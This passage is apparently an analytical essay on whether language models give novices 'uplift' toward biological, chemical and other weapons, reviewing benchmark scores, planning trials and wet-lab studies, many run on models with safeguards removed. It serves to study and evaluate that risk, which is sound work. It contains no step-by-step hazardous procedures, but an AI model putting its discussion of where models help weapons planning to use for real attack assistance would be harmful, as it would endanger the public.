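| Grok 4.6 | xAI | With images, production safeguards off | 67.4% |

The table is a poor way to rank these models because the question sets and the companies' methods differ. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. On open-ended ProtocolQA questions, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%, below its predecessor's 87.0%. The human scores used for comparison also depend on the questions. OpenAI's 2025 model card uses a different set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which the average human score is 40%.

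The models' lead over experts is much larger than these variations. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, and experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions that Reflection AI used. Models are answering written questions about practical laboratory knowledge better than virologists do, which weakens the argument that such knowledge can't be put into words.

But the VCT tests only part of the mechanism. Its questions already include the relevant details and list the candidate answers, whereas with the dense loaf, the model had to come up with the question about the dough's height itself. The VCT also has no follow-up in which a user reports that the advice failed. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous.

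Companies interpret the scores differently. Anthropic treats any VCT result at or above the expert average as notable. xAI reported the highest score in the table, but judged from its tests of hazardous knowledge that Grok 4.6 would give limited practical help even to a trained person.

Specialists take this ability seriously. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming models had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question combined these abilities, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to troubleshooting.

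### Where the fitting goes wrong

The process that produces "335 g" can also produce a number with no basis. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that specialists testing Claude Mythos 5.1 on planning tasks in biology and chemistry had found figures that were guesses, as well as tenfold scaling errors. A baker would notice a recipe that called for 3,350 g of flour in a small tin, but a beginner might miss a tenfold error in the yeast. Someone doing an unfamiliar laboratory procedure may not know roughly what any of the quantities should be. Such mistakes matter in practice, as the wrong advice in the 2025 laboratory trial showed.

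Anthropic's testers mostly used a version of the model without its usual training against harmful answers, and the company thinks such faults may be worse in that version. It also saw some of them in the final model.

Missing context causes failures that are harder to notice. The testers found that the model's first plans were optimistic and treated real practical obstacles as no problem. When somebody challenged a plan, the model readily revised it. In the bread example, the first answer might be that a cool oven hardly matters, and the model might correct this only after the baker mentions that the oven reaches just 160°C. How well the answer fits therefore depends partly on what the user thinks to mention. A group of scientifically trained Anthropic fellows who took part in the testing found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers.

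Some changes each have support in the baking literature, but perhaps nobody has tried them together. Using less water suits weak flour, and baking for longer suits a cool oven, but doing both in a small tin might dry the loaf out. Anthropic describes a similar problem in an exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Plant specialists noticed that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways, so combining them involved a trade-off that the model had not flagged.

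Published instructions usually worked for their author at least once, whereas an adapted version may never have worked for anyone. The baker can test an adapted recipe in an afternoon for the price of some flour. When an attempt takes weeks or uses scarce materials, a few reasonable-sounding changes that turn out to be wrong could use up all the time or materials a person has.

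## Do people plan better with AI than with the internet alone?

People usually write a plan before they try an unfamiliar procedure, and researchers can study plans without letting anyone carry them out. Most early uplift studies therefore asked people to plan a hazardous project or answer difficult technical questions, with or without a language model.

### The first trials found little

In 2024 RAND published the results of an exercise in which teams planned a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced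 a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Even the invented sweater trial, with 100 knitters, barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. With ten knitters, the same success rates would mean two successes against three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The models in RAND's exercise also dated from the summer of 2023, and their safeguards were on, so they refused some teams' requests. OpenAI's trial from the same period was larger, with 100 people, half of them experts, but it tested GPT-4. According to Gupta and colleagues, it found at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. These trials are now mainly of historical interest, because anyone planning something today would have much better models.

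### Higher scores on two-day plans

Anthropic's 2025 trials gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, so that it would not refuse and appear less capable than it was. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic found that people with its Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors.

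Gupta and colleagues report that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. They note that each group had only 8 to 10 people. In a group of eight, one person who scores 80 points higher than expected raises the average by 10 points, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

A better score also doesn't necessarily mean a proportionally better chance of success. A bread recipe with the right flour, water, tin and oven temperature but no yeast might earn 80% of the marks, yet the bread wouldn't rise. Amodei's estimate that models might double or triple the chance of success resembles Anthropic's ratios, but doubling a plan's score could leave its chance of working almost unchanged if one fatal mistake remains. The drop in critical errors is therefore more worrying than the rise in scores.

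### What "nearly five times" means

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a test with a clearer outcome. Non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9.

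The Institute, a British government body, scores protocols on a ten-point scale. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing, so a protocol that lacks one can't pass by doing well on everything else. The Institute also had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were realistic.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance of success means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which is a 54% chance, or 2.7 times the original 20%.

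How much the two measures differ depends on how well the internet group did:

| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The Institute didn't publish the success rates or the number of participants with its figure, so we can't tell which row is closest. Any of them would be a large effect, but most people with a model would still fail if the rise were from 5% to 20%, whereas most would succeed if it were from 50% to 82%.

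The Institute also found that models can write a detailed protocol suited to the reader's level of knowledge within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. Such a protocol may be clear to the reader but still assume equipment they don't have.

### Hard questions and low scores

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. "In silico" means all the work took place on computers. The tasks came from eight sets of questions and problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the AI condition could use several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

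Ten participants without a scientific or technical background did the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computer task each, either with or without AI. Alternating is a sensible way to cancel out differences in talent, but it means the results on most of the question sets come from the same ten people.

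Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it. This figure is an odds ratio, since they label the interval around it, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. The underlying rates are consistent with this, as accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. If the rate without AI was 4.8%, for instance, multiplying its odds by 4.16 gives a rate of 17.3%. The ratio of the rounded rates is about 3.4, and the difference is about 12 percentage points.

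*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter post, objected that the multiplier is less impressive than it sounds because accuracy was still only 17%. It also argued that most of the tasks were too harmless to provide much evidence about weapons. The first objection is partly fair, since someone who gets five out of six questions wrong isn't competent. But many of the questions used the strict marking of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. When Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the novices with AI were still ahead.

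Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had much less time. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on the virology questions. The comparison shows that AI and extra time together can make up for a lack of training on written questions, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to the AI.

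The novices often did worse than the models did alone. On questions about molecular biology techniques, models working by themselves scored 49.2%, and novices using models scored 25.3%. The way novices checked answers may explain the gap. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to think when they compared answers from different models. A beginner who checks a correct answer against a web page they have misunderstood may reject the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

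The novices did score higher than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields (27.8% to 21.1%). Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model may be particularly useful on such open-ended questions. But the result covers only 18 questions, and a few participants found some of them posted in full online.

Elsewhere, a novice could paste the question into a chatbot and copy out the reply, and using their own judgement could only lower their score. These scores are therefore a poor guide to adaptation, where the user has to describe the situation to the model.

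There are some signs that the models helped people do more than look things up. Participants submitted a best guess every half hour, and on most tasks the guesses improved over time for people with AI but hardly changed for people without it. The researchers also used a language model to classify what participants wrote about their work. Mentions of correcting a major error were 37 percentage points more common with AI, while mentions of independent research were about as common in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting errors may explain the better scores more than gathering information does. The interval around the 37-point difference runs from 6 to 67, so this needs further research. Participants had a different impression, as only 12% rated error detection the most useful kind of help, while 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information.

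### Amazon's study of new and revised plans

In July 2026, Amazon and specialists from the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a study by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon. The study is far larger than the earlier planning trials. It measured help with writing a plan from scratch ("generative uplift") separately from help with improving an existing plan ("revisionist uplift").

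More than 7,000 people received invitations, over 2,000 registered, and 527 took part, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. They worked in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first three, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The researchers left out complete beginners because they didn't expect beginners to be able to act on a model's advice. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, which no ordinary course teaches, so it had no minimum course requirement.

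Everyone in a domain received the same scenario, which fixed the weapon, the goal and the budget. The budget was $7,500 in three domains and $75,000 in the nuclear one. This made the plans comparable and stopped participants from solving practical problems by assuming a larger budget.

Within each domain, the researchers divided the participants into three groups of roughly 45:

- One group wrote a plan on the first day with an ordinary search engine, and revised it on a second day with the model.
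- Another wrote a plan with the search engine and then stopped.
- The last wrote a plan with the model from the start.

The first day lasted six hours and the second four. To measure how much the model helped people write plans from scratch, the researchers compared the last group's plans with all the plans written without the model. To measure how much it helped people revise, they compared the first group's plans before and after the second day. Amazon had not yet released the model, and participants knew it only by a made-up name. On average, they had about 19 separate conversations with it for each plan they wrote or revised with its help.

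At least two technical specialists and two specialists in security or terrorism marked every plan. They didn't know which plans had involved the model, and staff removed wording that would have revealed it, such as mentions of what the model had told a participant. The markers scored each stage for accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chance that each stage, and then the whole plan, would succeed.

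The researchers called uplift "material" only if the gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and covered at least 10% of the scale, which is 10 percentage points on an estimated chance of success. They also required gains on both measures, writing and revising.

Only the radiological domain passed:

| Domain | Material uplift | Assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery with the model | Rate in past cases |
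|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The fourth column gives the lower of the two panels' average estimates of the chance that a plan would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear case, the material. The last column gives the researchers' benchmark for reliability, which they took from records of real plots and thefts. The radiological benchmark is low because only 3 of 42 recorded plots reached the point of use. One more such case would have raised the benchmark from 7% to almost 10%.

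The chemical results suggest that uplift should not be judged by the quality of a model's answers. In 69% of the assisted chemical plans, specialists rated the instruction as at least as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, yet the model produced no technical uplift. Good answers add little if people can reach a similar plan by searching, or if their plans fail for a reason that the answers don't address. The same problem arises when a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is treated as a measure of danger.

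The 10-point rule also makes uplift hard to detect where nearly all plans are bad. Technical specialists gave the assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the plans written without the model had no chance, the 7-point gain would not have counted. A rise from 1% to 7% would matter a great deal in the real world, but specialists can't reliably tell such plans apart on paper, so a rule that ignores differences this small avoids many false alarms. Accuracy and completeness had more room to improve, and the biological plans showed no material uplift on those either.

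### When writing and revising give different answers

In at least one domain, the model had statistically significant effects on both writing and revising plans, but in opposite directions. In the chemical domain, the practical, non-scientific side of revised plans also improved, although the model had not improved the science. In the radiological domain, the clearest gain was in the technical quality of plans written from scratch with the model. Technical specialists gave those plans an average 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans that people had first written alone and then revised with the model. Security specialists rated the revised plans higher, at 28%, compared with 21% for those written from scratch.

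Gupta and colleagues conclude that writing and revising are different abilities, and that a study measuring only one of them could mislead. That seems right, but the revision measure is worse at isolating the model's effect, because no group revised without the model. The group that revised also had four extra hours and a second look at its work, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the time, the model or both. A fall in quality is easier to interpret, because extra time should normally help. If plans got worse anyway, the model's suggestions probably did some damage, or people rewrote parts that had been fine.

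Each suggestion may also have been sensible alone but wrong in combination with the others, like the changes that dried out the loaf. Someone who starts with the model at least gets a plan from one source, and may have fewer fixed ideas. People who have spent six hours on a plan could be reluctant to give up its central choice, even when that choice is the problem.

Revising a plan is closer to adaptation and troubleshooting than writing one is, because the person already has something specific to fix. But nobody had tried the plan, so these participants had no results to learn from and could only ask the model what might go wrong.

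The larger limitation is that nobody could test the plans by carrying them out, so the results are specialists' guesses about whether they would succeed. Amazon also tested the model before release, without the protections it later added. It then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the thresholds. The original finding is still good evidence that a model can materially improve a novice's plan, and that the effect varies a lot by subject, even with the same model and method.

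### The internet now contains AI

All of these studies compare AI with the internet, but search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries. Zhang and colleagues told their internet group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. They could track the use of models on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. A laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), blocked language models on its internet group's devices and network.

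Leaks of this kind make uplift look smaller. If a fifth of the internet group in the sweater trial secretly used a model and did as well as its other users, the group's success rate would rise from 40% to 44%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 16. If everyone in the group saw AI summaries that raised their success rate to 50%, the uplift would fall to 10 points, even though the knitters with the full model did no worse and people in general were getting more help from AI than before.

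Blocking AI makes its effect easier to isolate, but the comparison becomes less realistic every year because hardly anyone now searches the way Zhang and colleagues' control group did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many thresholds for dangerous capability refer to increasing what people can do without specifying whether those people already have AI. It also warns that users' habits and the models change during a trial.

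Companies differ on whether the baseline for comparison should include existing AI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, compared novices' use of a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Meta's framework, according to Gupta and colleagues, uses a baseline of textbooks, the internet and existing AI.

Using 2021 as the baseline gives an estimate of how much AI has added altogether, which matters to a government deciding how worried to be. A company deciding whether to release a model can use existing AI as the baseline to estimate how much the release would add, but this can miss a gradual build-up. If five models in a row each raise novices' success rate by 6 points over the one before, none reaches a 10-point threshold, but together they raise the rate by 30 points.

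The 2021 baseline is also hard to use, because researchers can't give participants the internet of 2021. They can block chatbots, but they can't easily remove everything people have since written with a chatbot's help. Participants who have used AI for three years may also keep the knowledge and habits they gained from it. The most useful trials would report results against both baselines, with one control group limited to older tools and another using whatever tools people ordinarily use.

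The results for AI also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's trial and Zhang and colleagues' study used models from 2025 or earlier, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give better advice on laboratory work than those from mid-2025. The older figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what a current model can do with its safeguards off.

### Separating the facts from the fitting

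The planning studies provide reasonable evidence that novices write better plans and answer more questions correctly with recent models than with the internet alone, but they don't show why. People with a model could use it to find facts, combine them, fit them to the scenario and check the result, and the final score doesn't separate these uses. The gains could therefore have come entirely from finding information faster.

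A study could test this by adding a third group to the people with the internet and the people with a model. This group would receive a static written dossier in which an expert has collected and explained every relevant public fact. None of these studies proposes this design, but it is based on a gap in their comparisons.

Suppose that 40% of knitters succeed with the internet, 52% with the dossier and 60% with a model. Having all the facts in one place then adds 12 percentage points, and the model's users do 8 points better than the dossier group. Those 8 points would have to come from something interactive, such as fitting the pattern to the knitter's own yarn or finding a mistake. If the dossier group also reached 60%, the sceptic's explanation would look much stronger, but it still wouldn't be certain, because the model might have missed some facts and made up for them with better fitting.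 A fourth group with both the dossier and the model would show whether that had happened.

The design only works if participants have different materials and the expert writes the dossier without knowing what each person will have. Otherwise the expert can fit the information to each person's situation in advance. In Amazon's study, everyone in a domain had the same goal and budget, so a sufficiently complete dossier could have contained the finished plan. A knitting trial would need to hand out different yarns and needles after the dossier was written.

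Such a study would also need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 52% and 60%. That is more than Amazon had in its whole study. Fewer people would be enough if the model's advantage over the dossier were larger.

No published trial appears to have used this design. The closest is one task in Zhang and colleagues' study, a long exercise in planning virology lab work. Both groups received the key scientific paper and had two hours to study it before starting. This was the only one of the eight sets on which AI didn't help. The internet group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because participants were given the paper, so the task tested how well they read it rather than how well they searched the literature.

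This result supports the sceptics, since we would expect it if models mostly help people find things. But only about 15 people took part, and some models refused to help. The instructions accidentally left out material worth three of the ten marks in one part of the task. The AI group did better on one of the six parts and worse on three. A single paper also contains much less information than a complete dossier, as the cancer replicators discovered. The participants only had to write their answers, so none of them found out whether their interpretation of the paper would have worked.

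## Does the help carry over to laboratory work?

Even with a good plan, a beginner in a laboratory can pick up the wrong bottle or let the cells die. Several teams have therefore put novices in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical materials, and given some of them a language model. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people for the largest published trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The results appeared in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

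### Five harmless tasks

Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

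Participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. They first learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, join pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that can't multiply by itself. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The core tasks stand in for parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so finishing them all wouldn't produce anything dangerous.

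For each task, participants got a goal but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out which machines to use, and choose materials from a spreadsheet that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The trial tested only part of adaptation. The laboratory was fully equipped, so participants had to choose the right materials but never had to manage without them. The trial therefore can't show how much a model helps people who lack the right materials or equipment. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory.

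### Ahead at most steps, but not at the end

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
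| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The risk ratio for the core tasks, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the model greatly lowering the chance of success, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group had a higher success rate and succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who left the trial, some of whom may have left because the work was going badly. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting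 for the number of tests.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval is consistent with no effect, but the result is evidence against a very large one.

They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of joining DNA. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would give, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. If a few more people in one group start well, that group can stay ahead throughout the task. When the researchers allowed for this by comparing how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and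 96%, depending on the task. This suggests that AI helped, but it is far from certain.

### How gains on single steps get lost

When every step of a task has to work, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a tiered wedding cake takes ten steps, and a beginner has a 70% chance of getting each one right. The chance of finishing is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%. If a model's help raises the chance at each step to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to 10.7%, which is nearly four times as high, but about nine in ten beginners still fail.

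Suppose that one step, the sugar flowers, depends on a hand skill that the model can't teach, and only 5% of beginners manage it. If beginners have a 70% chance of success at each of the other nine steps, their chance of finishing is 0.2%. If the model raises that 70% to 80%, their chance of finishing rises to 0.7%. This improvement would be hard to detect in a trial. With 77 people in each group, about half of such trials would end with nobody finishing in either group.

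These figures are for one try at each step, but the laboratory participants could try again. If a step has a 30% chance of working, the chance that it fails twice is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the chance of success within two tries is 51%. Within five tries, it is 83%. Each cell in the table below gives the beginner's chance of finishing the cake without the model and then with it, when every step gets the same number of tries.

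| Tries at each step | All ten steps rise from 70% to 80% | Nine steps rise, but one stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.8% → 10.7% | 0.2% → 0.7% |
| Two | 39% → 66% | 4.2% → 6.8% |
| Five | 98% → 99.7% | 22.1% → 22.6% |

With a second try, the model's advantage grows in percentage points, but by the fifth try it has almost disappeared. Nearly everyone gets through the ordinary steps eventually, so whether they finish depends on the sugar flowers. At that point, a model that helps only with the ordinary steps still saves time and ingredients but hardly changes who succeeds. Someone short of materials or time is closer to the first row of the table, and someone with plenty of both is closer to the last.

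The arithmetic assumes that steps and tries are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. It also assumes that the beginner notices a failure and can repeat the step. In practice, tries are often not independent. If 30% of beginners always manage a step and the other 70% misunderstand it and always fail, five tries give the same 30% success rate as one. Trying again helps the second group only if they change something, so they need to find out what went wrong.

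The trial's own results also suggest that success at one task was related to success at another. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could produce the virus. If success at joining DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 2.8% of the AI group and 2.2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual rates were two to three times as high, so the same people tended to succeed at both of the harder tasks. They may have been more able or more persistent, or have reached those tasks sooner. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

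### Too few people finished

Only nine people finished in all, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and the researchers calculated afterwards that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

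The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller increase. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices could do in eight weeks, but not that they had no effect.

Most specialists had expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the result. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% for the AI group and 30% for the internet group. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the closest, at 16% and 8%.

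The virologists forecast a success rate more than four times the actual rate for the internet group and more than seven times the actual rate for the AI group. This doesn't fit the idea that people who know laboratory work best will be the most doubtful about novices. However, the researchers had thought that growing cells would be hard for people without a teacher, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Specialists may be poor judges of which parts of their work a beginner will find difficult.

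### Faster requests, but no better choices

The DNA task comes closest to testing adaptation. Participants had a bank of 17 DNA pieces and two target products, and had to work out which pieces to join and by what method. A general guide to joining DNA wouldn't contain the answer, because it depends on the particular pieces.

People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. According to the trial's researchers, the models often produced wrong sequences and named the wrong materials. They were better at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, where the same general procedure suits most people. So in this trial, the models helped more with a routine procedure than with fitting a procedure to a particular set of materials. People worried about uplift emphasise the second kind of help.

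Rodriguez and colleagues found that the original count had also hidden many of the wrong choices. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task, the trial had recorded 56 as requesting the right ones. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt:

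| People in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 12 successes among 56 people suggest that most failed because of poor laboratory skill. In the new count, 12 of the 29 people who had a workable approach succeeded, or 41%. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable approach and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly a third of the whole AI group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, wrong advice seems to have been a large part of the problem, and AI companies can fix it more easily than poor laboratory skill.

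The new count also weakens the finding that AI users chose no better than the internet group. If any request that included the right pieces counted as correct, a person could have been marked correct for ordering half the bank. The notebooks are a better measure of what people had understood.

### Why participants preferred YouTube

The AI group used the models heavily, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet when the researchers asked at the end which resources had been helpful, both groups named YouTube most often. In the AI group, YouTube came ahead of every individual model partly because mentions of AI were split between several companies' models, so the result doesn't show that people would have given up AI before video.

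The researchers suggest that some skills, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Physical skill seemed the hardest kind of tacit knowledge to write down, and a video can show some of it without words. This helps explain the small difference between the groups, because both could watch the same videos. It also supports the sceptics in one respect, since a video is static information and can't answer questions about the viewer's own cells.

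Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks.

The researchers offer two explanations for why models that outscore experts on written tests helped novices so little. One is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details to give, what to ask next, or when an answer is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, makes the related point that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, whereas many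 earlier tests used charts and pictures that scientists had selected for publication.

The other explanation is that the participants didn't use the models well. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture. If this is right, the trial underestimates what a more practised user could do. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimate for heavier use was positive but very uncertain, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit.

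### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had the internet alone.

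On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. Even the first-attempt difference is weak evidence that the model helped. If it had made no difference, at least three of the four people who finished on the first attempt would still have been in the AI group about 26% of the time by chance.

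Nearly all the failed first attempts failed on the second day, and everyone who got through that day finished. Like the sugar flowers, the task therefore had one hard stage, but here the people with AI did better at it. The gap between the groups narrowed on the second attempt, as we would expect from the arithmetic. But experts had also advised people who were stuck, so the second-attempt results combine the effects of help from the model, help from a person, and practice.

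The most useful observation came during preparations for the study, when Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Its instructions reflected what laboratory equipment generally looks like rather than the machine in front of the volunteer. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although people then complained that its long answers slowed them down. Users can discover that a button is invented by looking for it, but they can't spot a wrong choice among 17 similar pieces of DNA that way.

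Anthropic ran a smaller trial in 2024, with eight people and basic laboratory procedures, and saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. That left little room for a model to help, so the trial is better evidence of how difficult the tasks were than of what the model can add. Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many have suggested. That seems fair for basic procedures, and the internet group's success at growing cells in the larger trial supports it. The low success rates in that trial's other tasks suggest that the conclusion doesn't extend to harder work.

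The UK AI Security Institute reported more positive results in December 2025. It said that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The Institute didn't give the number of participants or the success rate for people without a model, so this isn't yet a measure of uplift. More determined people may both ask more questions and finish more often, which would link use to success even if the answers were useless. The larger trial also found no clear effect from heavier use.

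The Institute's confidence rests partly on its written tests. The best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on its questions about failed experiments. On questions that pair a novice's request for help with a photograph, models overtook experts only in mid-2025, around the time of the eight-week trial, so its participants may have had models that were only just becoming good at interpreting pictures.

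### Would newer models do better?

The trial began with models now more than a year old, and participants got GPT-5 only in the trial's later weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task. The newer models also handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Both improvements should especially help novices, who write the worst questions and are the least able to spot a wrong answer. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift on that task.

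It is harder to predict how many more people would complete all three core tasks. Better advice about DNA would raise one low success rate. But only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, and Rodriguez and colleagues chose to study the step where they expected models to help most, because it could be done entirely on a computer. If the remaining difficulties are mostly physical, a better model could make the DNA task much easier and still leave most people unable to finish.

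Newer models also still struggle to apply what they know to a particular case. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in laboratory research and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the necessary knowledge, but a novice usually can't supply such a hint. However, these decisions, in drug discovery and genomics, are probably harder than helping a beginner follow an established method, and the agents worked without a person.

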